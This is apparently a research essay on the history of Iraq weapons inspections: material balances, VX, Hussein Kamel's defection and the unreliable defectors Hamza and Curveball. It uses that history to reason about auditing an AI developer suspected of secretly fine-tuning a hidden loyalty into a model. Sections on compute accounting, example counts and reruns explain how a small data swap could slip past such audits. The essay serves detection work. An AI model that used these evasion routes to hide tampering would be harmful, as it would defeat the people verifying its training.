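Bank records were harder to use because they meant little until inspectors understood how Iraq had organized and paid for its programs. Inspectors could then use the codes on accounts, contracts and letters of credit to identify which organization's budget had paid for a purchase.

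Iraq also had to guess how much the inspectors knew. It was aware that they had talked to some suppliers, but not which ones or what they had learned, so in many cases it named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. Publishing everything UNSCOM had learned would have lost this advantage.

Secrecy also helped the inspectors deal with suppliers. Ekéus did not name them publicly so that they would keep cooperating, and governments handed over their most sensitive records only once they trusted the inspectors to protect them. Some governments and companies still refused to say how much they had helped Iraq, so important purchases remained unexplained.

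### The nerve agent VX

The growth media case was unusually simple, with one kind of material, a known total and a poor excuse. Establishing what Iraq had done with VX took much longer. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a much larger program. In 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and had produced or bought about 710 tonnes of the chemicals needed to make it.

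UNMOVIC's review credits six kinds of evidence, combined with inspections of the sites. Each of them left something open.

| Evidence | What it contributed | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | Iraq had acquired large amounts of ingredients | Whether it had used them |
| Former suppliers | Support for the purchase data | What happened after delivery |
| Document searches | Some records of VX work | What the missing records contained |
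| Interviews with Iraqi staff | Gaps in Iraq's declarations | What belonged in the gaps |
| Defectors | More information about putting VX into weapons | Whether they were right |
| Laboratory samples | Traces of VX breakdown products | How much VX there had been |

The laboratory results were mixed. In 1998 one laboratory found breakdown products of VX on fragments of missile warheads, and Iraq disputed the finding. Three laboratories then tested other fragments. All three found signs of a decontamination compound, but only one found a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent, and that agent was not necessarily VX.

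The purchase data could only give an upper limit on how much VX Iraq had made. UNSCOM calculated in October 1995 that Iraq had made enough of one ingredient, which had no other use, for about 90 tonnes of VX. Iraq had enough of two others for more than 400 tonnes, about a hundred times the 3.9 tonnes it later said it had made. Nobody fully verified Iraq's declared figure. UNMOVIC concluded that the VX Iraq produced was impure and decayed within days or weeks, but it could not tell whether Iraq had ever mastered production on an industrial scale.

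### When the numbers mislead

A material balance is no more accurate than its starting figure, even if it looks exact. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) warns that many of its balances began with totals that Iraq had declared but nobody had fully verified.

In July 1998, an inspector briefly saw a document at Iraq's air force headquarters. According to UNSCOM, it indicated that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If so, Iraq might have had that many more bombs left in 1991. UNSCOM said the discrepancy undermined the starting point of its whole account of Iraq's chemical weapons. But the Iraq Survey Group found no such stock after the 2003 invasion, so Iraq's records may have been wrong.

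The growth media total changed as well. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts the imports at 42 tonnes, which would make the gap 20 tonnes instead of 17. In 1999 UNSCOM decided it could not present any balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either side of it.

Some of the bad records were the inspectors' own. In September 1991 they supervised the destruction of many empty bombs without recording the markings, and some of the bombs later turned out to have been meant for biological agents. They also destroyed the growth media at Al Hakam without sampling it, so the labels were their only evidence of what the containers held.

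Gaps can have innocent causes, too. Iraq declared that it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas shortly after the Gulf War. This is plausible, because armies do lose things in defeat, and inspectors later found a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site. Iraq had also bought more of some materials than it needed because it expected export controls to tighten. After destroying its records, it filled in parts of its declarations from memory, by guessing, or by working backward from other figures. UNMOVIC thought in 2007 that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate.

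Investigators can also easily mistake what a program could have made for what it did make. UNMOVIC criticized the UN's own biological inspectors for estimating Iraq's output from its growth media, equipment, staff and the theoretical time needed for each batch, without giving enough weight to how productive Iraqi plants really were. The Los Angeles Times went further and described the imported media as enough to produce bacteria that could "kill everyone in the world many times over". That description is based on the size of the order, which is very limited evidence about Iraq's weapons.

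### Who holds a developer's records?

An AI developer also buys most of what it needs from other companies. If its leaders were under suspicion, an investigator could ask those companies for their records, much as UNSCOM did.

| Record | Who else may hold it | What it might expose | How a small group could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud time | Chip sellers; cloud providers | A large undeclared training run | Use chips the company already has |
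| Electricity | The utility company | A data center working harder than declared | Run a job too small to notice |
| Training data | Data contractors | A strange or undeclared order | Write the examples, or have a model write them |
| Payroll | Payroll firms; tax authorities | An unexplained team or bonus | Use existing staff |
| Payments | Banks; card companies | Secretly rented computers | Pay from a private account |

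The contractors may be the best of these sources. Developers pay outside firms to write and grade examples for post-training, and a firm asked for thousands of conversations favoring one executive would probably remember the request, even if it had refused the job. As with Iraq's drums, what the company ordered could reveal more than how much it ordered. The order could also be innocent, since a company might want such examples to test a model for favoritism. An investigator should ask to see the examples before drawing a conclusion.

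Payroll records would usually be weak evidence. Iraq's programs employed thousands of people, whereas a handful of engineers could add a hidden loyalty to an AI model during their normal work. A large bonus to one of them would prove nothing, because AI companies routinely pay large bonuses.

Payments can be hard to trace, as Iraq's cash deals were. A leader who rented computers through a friend's company would leave a record with the cloud provider, but the investigator would have to know whose account to ask about. The developer charges each internal computing job to a project code. Like Iraq's account codes, that code could show whose budget paid for the job.

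### Accounting for computing power

The material balance carries over most directly to computing power, or "compute". A chip can do only so much work in an hour, so an investigator who knows how many chips a company has can compare the hours available with the hours the company accounts for:

owned + rented − declared jobs − idle time = unexplained

Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and rents none. In 90 days they provide 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours.

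A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, the model processes. Training a model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token, on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would take about 83 million chip-hours.

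Suppose somebody fine-tunes a finished copy of the same model on 10,000 examples that teach it a hidden loyalty. Each example has 1,000 tokens, and the model trains on the full set three times, for a total of 30 million tokens. The same arithmetic gives 125 chip-hours, or about two hours on 64 chips.

| | Full training run | Small post-training change |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 20 trillion | 30 million |
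| Operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Chip-hours | 83 million | 125 |
| Share of the 90-day supply | 39 percent | 0.00006 percent |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $167 million | $250 |
| Electricity at 1.4 kilowatts per chip | 117 million kilowatt-hours | 175 kilowatt-hours |

Suppose too that the investigator can account for the company's computing to within 1 percent, which would be very good. That leaves an uncertainty of 2.16 million chip-hours. The full training run is almost 40 times larger than this uncertainty, so it would be hard to hide, but the small change is about 17,000 times smaller than it. Even if training in the loyalty took a hundred times as many examples, the computing used would still be far inside the margin of error.

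An honest company would also have unexplained chip-hours, because jobs crash, engineers forget tests they ran, and records go missing. At $2 an hour, the 1 percent is worth more than $4 million, enough for a suspicious investigator to imagine many secret projects. Concluding that those projects exist would be the same mistake as treating Iraq's ingredients as finished weapons.

The people behind the loyalty might not need any extra computing. If they replaced 10,000 ordinary examples in a planned training run with 10,000 of their own of the same length, the run would take the same amount of time and electricity, so the compute balance would be zero.

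An investigator could count examples instead:

bought + written in-house − discarded = used in training

Suppose contractors' invoices show 2 million examples, and the company reports writing another 500,000 and discarding 300,000. The run should then contain 2.2 million. If the training records show 2.21 million, the investigator can ask where the other 10,000 came from. This count can detect much smaller discrepancies than counting chip-hours can. But replacing examples one for one would defeat it too, and because only the contractors' figure comes from outside the company, the company could change either of the other two to make the total match, as Iraq apparently did with its growth media.

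### Checking training from outside

Most recent work on verifying AI development is about large projects, on the assumption that the danger comes from very capable models. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³, and enforce these limits by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. The treaty isn't meant to catch the small change in the example, which takes less than 1/500 of the operations allowed under the lower limit.

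*Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise focuses on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. It proposes combining monitoring of chips and networks with evidence from people, including whistleblowers. These layers would be largely independent, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to get past the others. Similarly, no one kind of evidence was enough for UNMOVIC in the case of VX.

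Research is harder to check than training, because a new idea or a few lines of code may leave hardly any trace in a company's computing or electricity use. Scher's signed code ledger and resident auditors are meant to address this problem.

The most useful of these checks for finding a hidden loyalty is probably to rerun part of the training on the declared data, from one saved version of the model to the next. If someone had secretly swapped in 10,000 other examples, the result should differ from the company's version, even if both runs used the same amount of computing. Chips working in parallel also introduce small differences, so the auditors would need to know how large a mismatch to expect without any swap. A log kept by an outside party could help confirm that the company had not replaced the saved versions or the data since the original run. But if the planted examples were in the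 declared data all along, the rerun would match, and someone would still have to read the data to find them.

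## What came out after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995?

Iraq's government disclosed more in the two weeks after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan than Kamel told the inspectors. Before anyone from UNSCOM had questioned him, Iraq admitted that it had filled 191 bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and it led inspectors to more than half a million pages of hidden records. It probably did so because it did not know what Kamel would say. When the inspectors interviewed him, he mostly confirmed what Iraq had just admitted, added a few things, and got others wrong. A senior defector from an AI company could frighten its leaders in the same way, but they could much more easily find out what the defector knew, and the guilty ones would have more to lose by confessing.

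### How close Iraq had come

In an assessment that the United Nations published on 20 June 1995, UNSCOM said it was confident that Iraq no longer had any significant missile or chemical capability. Some questions remained, but UNSCOM saw no pattern in them that suggested Iraq was hiding weapons. It also accepted that war and secret destruction had made it impossible to account for every item. Iraq's refusal to discuss its biological program seemed to be the only remaining obstacle to a clean report.

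Iraq's leaders saw their position in much the same way. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with the Revolutionary Council* (1995) is a transcript of a 2 May meeting where Tariq Aziz told Saddam that four of the five files were finished except for small details. The fifth was biology. "We did actually produce biological weapons," Aziz said, and he added that UNSCOM had drawn the right conclusion from Iraq's purchases of growth media.

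Kamel joined the meeting later. He complained that whenever Iraq admitted one problem and fixed it, Rolf Ekéus raised another. He wanted Iraq to "start trouble" with the inspectors, because the world ignored Iraq's suffering until there was a crisis.

### Two weeks in August

On 17 July 1995, Saddam announced that Iraq would stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved toward lifting sanctions. A few days later, his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. UNSCOM's October 1995 report gives the dates of what followed.

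Ekéus reached Baghdad on 4 August and received a new "full, final and complete disclosure" of the biological program. In it, Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting any into weapons. Aziz repeated the deadline the next day and asked Ekéus to pass it on to the Council. Ekéus got back to New York on 7 August and immediately received another message from Aziz insisting that the deadline was serious.

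Kamel left Baghdad that same day and arrived in Amman, Jordan, on 8 August. He travelled with his brother, their children and their wives, who were both daughters of Saddam. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, suggests that he defected mainly because of his feud with Saddam's son Uday. On 12 August Kamel held a press conference and called for Saddam's overthrow.

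The next day Amer Rashid, the oil minister and a former head of the weapons industries, invited Ekéus back to Baghdad. In his letter he claimed the government had discovered that Kamel was responsible for hiding important information. Kamel had supposedly ordered the technical staff to say nothing to the inspectors and to keep these orders from Aziz and Rashid. The IAEA received an identical letter. The May transcript shows that the story was false, at least for biology. Aziz had explained the purpose of the growth media to Saddam and had remarked that Rashid knew the figures. On 14 August Aziz withdrew the deadline.

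Ekéus and Mauricio Zifferero, who led the IAEA Action Team, arrived on 17 August. That evening Aziz blamed Kamel again and promised full cooperation with no time limit. In a separate meeting on biology, Iraq withdrew the declaration it had made 13 days earlier and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads just before the Gulf War. Iraq said 113 of these weapons held botulinum toxin, 60 held anthrax and 18 held aflatoxin, a mold poison that causes liver cancer. Crews had moved them to four sites in early January 1991 and left them there throughout the war. UNSCOM stressed that it had only Iraq's word for this.

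Over the next two days Iraq admitted that it had built its own engines for Scud-type missiles and had misrepresented its missile tests. It gave the IAEA some papers during the talks, but on 20 August, as Ekéus was about to leave, he complained publicly that he had not received a single document to check the new claims against. Shortly afterward Rashid asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that Rashid said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found metal and wooden boxes packed with papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and photographs, as well as some forbidden weapons parts.

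Ekéus traveled home through Jordan and met Kamel in Amman on the evening of 22 August. By then Iraq had already admitted to the biological weapons and the missile engines and handed over the boxes.

### The boxes in the chicken house

Kamel probably never kept the documents at his chicken farm. *Regime Strategic Intent* describes how they got there. After he fled, Saddam's son Qusay summoned Colonel Walid al-Nasiri, the Special Republican Guard officer who was storing the weapons records in a safe house near the Republican Palace. Guard trucks took the boxes to a farm west of Baghdad, and Walid received orders to burn them. His men burned about a quarter of the documents over nearly two days. Then a security official told him to stop and send the rest to Kamel's farm, because somebody had thought of using them to incriminate Kamel.

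The convoy arrived at night, and the men had unloaded the boxes by seven in the morning. A second convoy brought aluminum and special steel that Iraq had bought for enriching uranium. The discovery of the documents was poorly staged. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old. When they asked how Iraq had found the documents, they heard several fanciful stories that were quickly discredited.

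The size of the collection is uncertain. UNSCOM first counted "well over half a million pages", most of them about the nuclear program. An IAEA report published in Spanish by the United Nations (1995) mentions hundreds of thousands of nuclear pages, and a later one, also published by the United Nations (1995), gives almost a million. The later figure may be higher partly because it seems to include papers that Iraq handed over during talks in Baghdad. Barton Gellman, a Washington Post reporter interviewed in Frontline's *a defector's revelations*, puts the whole collection at a million pages. Even if the boxes held only half a million pages, and those were three-quarters of the original archive, the fire had destroyed about 170,000 others.

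The missing records mattered more than the exact number of boxes. The boxes came mainly from individual weapons sites, whose directors had picked out their most important technical papers in 1991. They held nothing from the headquarters of the Military Industrialization Corporation, which ran the weapons plants, or from the Defense Ministry's archives, although senior Iraqis had recently indicated that the ministry's records were intact. UNSCOM also expected more records on production and foreign suppliers. The Iraq Inquiry notes that the chemical production records covered only seven months of 1988. Gellman reports that the biological papers described research but not how Iraq had put agents into weapons.

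UNSCOM concluded that Iraq was still withholding documents. The fire, or the way the site directors had made their selection in 1991, could have caused some of the gaps, but Iraq certainly kept some papers back. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, officials later locked up financial records they considered too valuable to destroy and too controversial to declare, and left them with an intelligence agent.

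The boxes still disproved Iraq's claim that it had destroyed all its weapons documents in 1991. UNSCOM had always doubted the claim, since no government was likely to burn every record of research that had cost billions of dollars. In a December 1995 report to the Security Council, UNSCOM said the documents had greatly speeded up its work. Inspectors used them to check Iraq's new statements and work out where else to look.

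### Three hours in Amman

UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records the interview with Kamel. Ekéus and Zifferero asked questions along with Nikita Smidovich, an UNSCOM inspector who took the notes. An official of the Jordanian royal court interpreted.

The inspectors often supplied the answers themselves when they questioned Kamel. Ekéus opened the discussion of biology by explaining a diagram of Iraq's program. When he asked about missile warheads, Kamel replied that there had been very few. "25?" Ekéus asked, and Kamel said yes. Iraq had given Ekéus that number five days earlier. Kamel's agreement is weak confirmation, because he might also have agreed to 20 or 30. An open question, such as how many warheads Iraq had filled and where, would have been a better test.

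Zifferero was more careful with one document, a letter about the nuclear program supposedly sent to Kamel. He showed it to Kamel and waited until Kamel had called it false before saying that the IAEA had reached the same conclusion. Kamel then pointed out mistakes in the letter.

Kamel's most important claim was that Iraq had no forbidden weapons left. "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed," he said, adding that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He was vague about when the biological weapons were destroyed, placing it first after the inspections began, then before the inspectors arrived, then in the month they came.

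But Iraq had kept the means to start again. Kamel said it still had blueprints and molds for making missiles, and nuclear blueprints on microfiche. The Special Republican Guard was also hiding two Russian missile launchers, one complete and one in pieces, in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear program. Kamel did not know the location but named two people who would, Qusay and a Guard general. Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers when it had destroyed all the missiles. Kamel called keeping them "the first step to return to production", though he also thought the inspectors overestimated the importance of launchers, which Iraq could build at any time.

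He then sent for Major Izzadin al-Majid, the officer who had hidden missile equipment in 1991. The major remembered two molds on his farm, but said someone had taken them away in 1992. He knew nothing about the launchers.

Kamel also confirmed in the interview that Iraq had developed its uranium centrifuges at Rashdiyah, which it was still trying to keep out of its declarations. He described an engine design for a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometers, about five weeks before UNSCOM obtained information from Iraq on designs of that range. He warned that weapons staff had orders to take documents home, and predicted "a new war of searches". In 1997 the head of the weapons industries made his employees certify, on pain of death, that they had no such documents, and scientists turned in rooms full of them.

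A summary can easily misrepresent what a witness meant. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* reports that Kamel mentioned a nuclear project at Sodash that the inspectors did not know about. In UNSCOM's notes, Sodash sounds more like a building site where workers had dug up old enrichment equipment. Kamel also told Zifferero that no nuclear work was continuing.

Kamel had his own reputation to protect. He said he had decided to "disclose everything so that Iraq could return to normal", but only three months earlier he had urged Saddam to pick a fight with the inspectors. Near the end he listed three "jokes" that Baghdad was telling about him: that he had been the one hiding the programs, that he was a CIA agent, and that the documents had been hidden at his farm. The third was false if the later testimony about Walid's trucks is right. The first was partly true, because Kamel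 had directed much of the hiding in 1991, though with the leadership's knowledge.

### What each source contributed

Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons program on 1 July, and to the weapons themselves before Ekéus met Kamel. Accounts of the episode still often credit Kamel with everything that came out. Frontline's introduction, for example, lists an extensive biological weapons program among the things he revealed. Kamel also talked to Western intelligence agencies, so the interview is not a complete record of what he said, but it can be compared with the other two sources.

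| Subject | Iraq's government | Kamel on 22 August | Haidar farm documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Admitted filling 191 bombs and warheads | Agreed to the number of warheads when Ekéus suggested it | Described research, not the filling of weapons |
| The nerve agent VX | Defended its earlier account until inspectors confronted it with the documents | Said the program ended with the Iran-Iraq war in 1988 | Revealed a larger program, which UNSCOM concluded ran until December 1990 |
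| Missile engines | Admitted making them | Confirmed it | Included papers from the engine project |
| Nuclear program | Admitted a rushed effort in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel | Denied the rushed effort | Indicated that work stopped in January 1991 because of bombing |
| Weapons still in Iraq | None | None, but two missile launchers | Could not settle the question |

Kamel disclosed less than the government did about the 1990 bomb effort, and his account of VX was less accurate than the documents. He may have forgotten or been protecting himself, since he had run both programs. He and the government agreed on whether weapons remained, but the documents could not prove them right.

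### The end of the favorable report

By October, UNSCOM had lost the confidence it had in June. Iraq now said that some warheads and bombs previously counted as chemical were biological, so the totals for chemical weapons were wrong. Iraq had also built its own missile engines, so accounting for the imported missiles was no longer enough. UNSCOM told the Security Council that it had no reliable count of Iraq's missiles, could not rule out hidden stocks of VX, and had to revise some of its earlier assessments.

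In December, UNSCOM reported that the disclosures about biology and VX had confirmed what it had long believed. That was fair for biology but less fair for chemical weapons, because in June it had assured the Council that it had "a good overall picture" of them.

UNSCOM had misjudged how much Iraq had done and how much it was hiding, but it was much closer to the truth about what Iraq still had. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that by the mid-1990s Iraq had essentially no militarily significant stocks of forbidden weapons, which is roughly what UNSCOM had believed about missiles and chemicals in June and what Kamel said in August. The August disclosures exposed Iraq's lies, which made it much harder to believe that the stocks were gone. Robin Wright, a Los Angeles Times correspondent whom Frontline also interviewed, thought that the whole crisis might have ended in 1995 if Kamel had not defected.

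Iraq had expected credit for the documents, but inspectors asked more questions, supervised the destruction of its biological weapons plants, and began searching the security units around Saddam. *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Iraq learned to associate cooperation with "increased scrutiny, prolonged sanctions, and the threat of war".

### Kamel's return

Kamel had little success in exile. On 19 February 1996 he told Agence France-Presse that he would soon go home and had no quarrel with Saddam. Iraqi intelligence kept a summary of the interview, which survives as Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report written by General Husayn Kamil Hasan requesting permission* (1996). He and his brother returned that month, apparently with a promise of a pardon.

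When the brothers returned, officials separated them from their families and put them under house arrest. Saddam's daughters divorced them within days. Ali Hasan al-Majid, one of Saddam's senior advisers, then led a group of relatives to the house to restore the family's honor. Kamel, his brother, their father, their sister and her children died in the shooting. Saddam endorsed the killings but claimed he would have stopped them if he had known, because "when I pardon, I mean it."

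Ekéus had suggested meeting Kamel again once the inspectors had studied the boxes. After February 1996 nobody could ask him about what they contained.

### Why Iraq confessed

The timing of the disclosures is the best evidence that fear drove them. On 4 August Iraq formally denied having filled any biological weapons, even though UNSCOM's experts had warned it in July that its draft declaration was deficient. On 17 August it admitted filling 191. Between those dates Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, left the country, and the inspectors made no major discovery.

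The Iraqi government did not know how much Hussein Kamel was revealing. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995) describes a committee that met on 28 August, three weeks after he left, to discuss why he had gone and who had helped him. Its members concluded that he had apparently told the Americans about a plan to invade Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. They were probably right, since he had mentioned such a plan to Ekéus six days before the meeting. But the committee was still guessing, and its report contains little on what he might have revealed about weapons.

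A simple calculation shows why uncertainty can lead to a confession. Suppose the owner of a secret loses *D* if it comes out, plus a penalty *P* if they had denied it. Let *p* be the chance that it comes out without a confession.

cost of confessing = *D*

expected cost of silence = *p* × (*D* + *P*)

Confessing does the owner of a secret less harm than concealing it when the chance of exposure (*p*) is greater than *D* ÷ (*D* + *P*). If the penalty for lying (*P*) is as large as the harm from the secret coming out (*D*), the owner should confess once the chance of exposure exceeds one-half. In early August that chance was high for the production of biological agents but much lower for the filling of weapons. Kamel's defection raised it for everything he knew.

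A witness can therefore be useful even before being interviewed, as long as the other side does not know what the witness will say. Once it knows, it can admit those items and stay silent about the rest. Ekéus, by luck or design, heard the Iraqi government's new account before he interviewed Kamel, so the government had to decide what to admit without knowing what Kamel would tell him.

Speed also helped the inspectors. Iraq handed over boxes containing evidence against its own chemical declaration, and in September its officials still insisted the declaration was complete. Probably nobody had had time to read the papers first.

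But fear also led Iraq to destroy evidence. It first reacted by burning the archive, and the inspectors have three-quarters of it only because someone in Baghdad saw a better use for it.

### Would a company's leaders react in the same way?

Suppose the head of post-training at an AI company resigns and goes to the government, which already suspects the company's leaders of giving a model a hidden loyalty. Whether the leaders would then begin to disclose anything depends first on how much the defector could know. Kamel had supervised every weapons program and much of the effort to hide them. A head of post-training might know which datasets went into a model and who had asked for unusual changes. A junior engineer who had prepared one file would worry the leaders much less.

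The company's leaders could also find out what a defector knew much more easily than Iraq could, by checking which files the person had opened and whom they had written to. If only four people knew about the plan, each of them probably remembers what the others knew. The leaders could then admit exactly what the defector knew. But they could not be sure whether the defector had kept private copies or heard something over lunch. Investigators could preserve this uncertainty by keeping the interview secret and not hinting at its contents when they question the company. A defector who first told everything to a newspaper would remove it.

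The penalties for lying may also be too small. At the maximum European competition fines, *D* is 10 percent of turnover and *P* is 1 percent, so confessing is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 percent. A chief executive who had secretly made a model serve his own interests would lose his job and perhaps his freedom by confessing, so almost no extra penalty for lying would persuade him to confess.

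Directors, lawyers and executives who had no part in a company's plan to conceal have less to lose than the executive who ordered it. A defection might badly frighten them by showing how much they did not know, and some of them could order a search of the files. Saddam's government had nobody with that kind of independence. A defection is therefore more likely to produce disclosures from a company's board than from the executive who ordered the concealment.

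Iraq could also blame Kamel, which let it release the documents without admitting that Saddam and Aziz had known about them. A company could likewise claim that a rogue employee who had just left had tampered with the model. Investigators should take the files but distrust the explanation, especially since few questions matter more in this case than who gave the order.

Auditors would also have to move faster than UNSCOM did. Ten days passed between Kamel's departure and Ekéus's return to Baghdad. In that time a company could delete far more than Walid's men burned, or have software read half a million pages and remove the damaging ones before handing over the rest. Preservation orders would need to go to the cloud and backup providers before the company learned the defector was talking.

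If the company were innocent, its leaders would have nothing to confess, however frightened they were. They would probably deny everything and call the defector a liar, but guilty leaders might do the same if they thought the defector knew very little. The lack of a confession after a defection would therefore not show whether the company was guilty.

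## How reliable were defectors and interviewed scientists, and would a company's staff talk?

Testimony was most useful to the inspectors when they used it to decide which records to request. It misled governments most when they relied on a witness nobody had properly checked. The defector Hussein Kamel was right that Iraq had no forbidden weapons left, but an exiled nuclear engineer and an informant code-named Curveball helped convince people that Iraq was building weapons when it had given them up. Scientists inside Iraq were often too frightened to speak frankly, and some were hiding things from their own government. An AI company's staff would have much less to fear, but perhaps only two or three would know about a hidden loyalty.

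### Hamza and the forged letter

Khidir Hamza joined Iraq's nuclear program in 1972 and left the country in August 1994. According to the American commentator Daniel Pipes, who interviewed him in 2001, Hamza was director general of the nuclear weapons program by 1987. In UNSCOM's notes of his August 1995 interview, Kamel called Hamza "a professional liar" who was useless and always looking for promotion. But he also placed Hamza in a design center in Baghdad, so the two accounts agree that Hamza worked in the program and differ mainly on how important he was. Kamel may have wanted to belittle a rival defector.

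Hamza's departure date matters more than his rank, because he left Iraq in August 1994 and could not have seen anything that happened there afterwards. Yet the House Armed Services Committee's *Iraq's Weapons Mass Destruction Program and Technology Exports* (2002) lists him as a witness at a hearing in September 2002. *Pentagon sent man at the heart of a ‘fake documents’ scandal* (Hughes, 2003) reports that Hamza told a British newspaper the same month that Iraq was close to making a nuclear bomb.

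He had a lot to gain from being believed. The United States refused to admit him for a year after he fled. He later published a memoir, *Saddam's Bombmaker*, and in 2003 the Pentagon sent him to Iraq to help oversee its nuclear industry. The IAEA provided the best check on his claims. It found no evidence of a nuclear weapons program in 237 inspections at 148 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

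Hamza's name was also attached to a forgery. On 2 April 1995 the Sunday Times in London reported that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. Its evidence was two one-page documents it had received anonymously, supposedly official Iraqi letters from spring 1994. The paper named Hamza as their source. An IAEA official told The Independent that the agency could not dismiss the documents as totally implausible.

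IAEA's *Note du Secrétaire général* (1995) describes the investigation that followed. In May a journalist in another country supplied three more documents on the same subject, but the agency soon established that they had the same origin as the first set, so they were not independent confirmation. The agency compared both sets with papers that inspectors had seized in Baghdad in September 1991, questioned Iraqis who were supposedly involved, visited sites, and took environmental samples.

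The forger had made four kinds of mistakes. The technical terms did not match Iraqi usage, and the layout suggested that somebody had clumsily adapted genuine Iraqi papers. Experts from nuclear-armed states found parts of the science implausible. Names, titles and organization charts were also wrong. In July the agency concluded that the documents were not authentic.

The letter that Maurizio Zifferero showed Kamel in Amman five weeks later was probably one of these documents. The inspectors had received it by fax in April and linked it to Hamza. It was a good test of Kamel's honesty, because a defector who wanted to please his hosts could have vouched for it. Kamel rejected it and suggested it might be Egyptian.

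Nobody has established who wrote the documents. Hamza said in 1998 that an impostor had supplied them, but Hughes points out that admitting to them would have ruined Hamza's credibility. An opponent of Saddam would have had a motive to write them, since evidence of a new bomb program would have made it harder for Iraq to get sanctions lifted. Hughes found that the Sunday Times never reported the IAEA's conclusion.

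### Curveball

In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer, later code-named Curveball, began telling German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile factories. According to the Iraq Survey Group's summary of his account, he said Iraq had built seven of these units and started production in three. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports from him by September 2001. Largely because of these reports, US intelligence changed its assessment from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it "has" them. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on the reports when he spoke to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

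Accounts of what Curveball could have known still conflict. The WMD Commission, a US inquiry into these intelligence failures, reports that he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed several coworkers. But the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that five senior German officials said he had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. A CIA officer who doubted him thought he had seen some of what he described and embellished the rest. She noticed that he had been more helpful when he needed resettlement than after he had the equivalent of a green card.

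The Germans would not let American officials question Curveball, and said he spoke no English. One American did meet him in May 2000, to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive, but the visitor reported that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The Defense Intelligence Agency never tried to establish whether he was reliable, because it saw itself as a mere "conduit" for his reports.

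CIA analysts trusted him mainly because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound. That was weak evidence, since a chemical engineer could probably have invented a workable design. According to an internal memorandum, American contractors had also replicated the design and found that it worked. Aftergood (2006), in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, reports that an arms control expert who investigated this concluded that the contractors had apparently only made drawings.

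Satellite images contradicted one detail of Curveball's account. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noted that a wall blocked the path he said the trailers took at one site. The analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. By that reasoning, they could have dismissed any photograph that contradicted him.

Three other sources each gave one report that seemed to support Curveball. One withdrew his claim in October 2003. American officials had judged another a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody retracted his report, and analysts were using it again within two months.

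In the fall of 2002 a representative of the German service privately told a senior CIA officer that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up. He added that his service would deny this if asked, to avoid embarrassment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, a CIA officer said he had warned the agency's director by phone around midnight before Powell's speech. The director said he did not recall any such warning.

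In May 2004 the CIA recalled Curveball's reports as fabricated. Coalition forces had found two suspicious trailers in Iraq, and Curveball, shown photographs, had said that parts of them resembled parts of the mobile factories he had described. The Iraq Survey Group found that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

### How governments used Kamel's testimony

Kamel had run the programs he described, but governments used his testimony selectively. In a speech on 26 August 2002, US Vice President Dick Cheney said Washington had learned from defectors, including Kamel, that Iraq had resumed its nuclear effort. But Kamel had left Iraq seven years earlier and had told Zifferero that no nuclear work was continuing.

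He had also said that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons. Democracy Now! describes him as one of the US and British governments' top sources on Iraq's earlier programs, but the public learned of this statement only when Newsweek reported it, shortly before the invasion. The statement deserved some weight because he was asking for foreign help to overthrow Saddam, and a hidden arsenal would have strengthened his case. But he was vague about when Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons, and he could not have known about anything Iraq made after he left. A fair summary in 2002 would have mentioned his claim and how old it was.

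### Interviews inside Iraq

Inspectors also interviewed many of the people who had worked in Iraq's weapons programs. These interviews were often poor, partly because of how the inspectors conducted them. UNMOVIC's review says that many inspectors asked vague questions in the hope that an answer would reveal something, which did not work. They sometimes announced interviews in advance so that the right people would be there, but this also gave Iraq time to coach those people. Iraq had coached witnesses for years to give a false date for the destruction of missile launchers.

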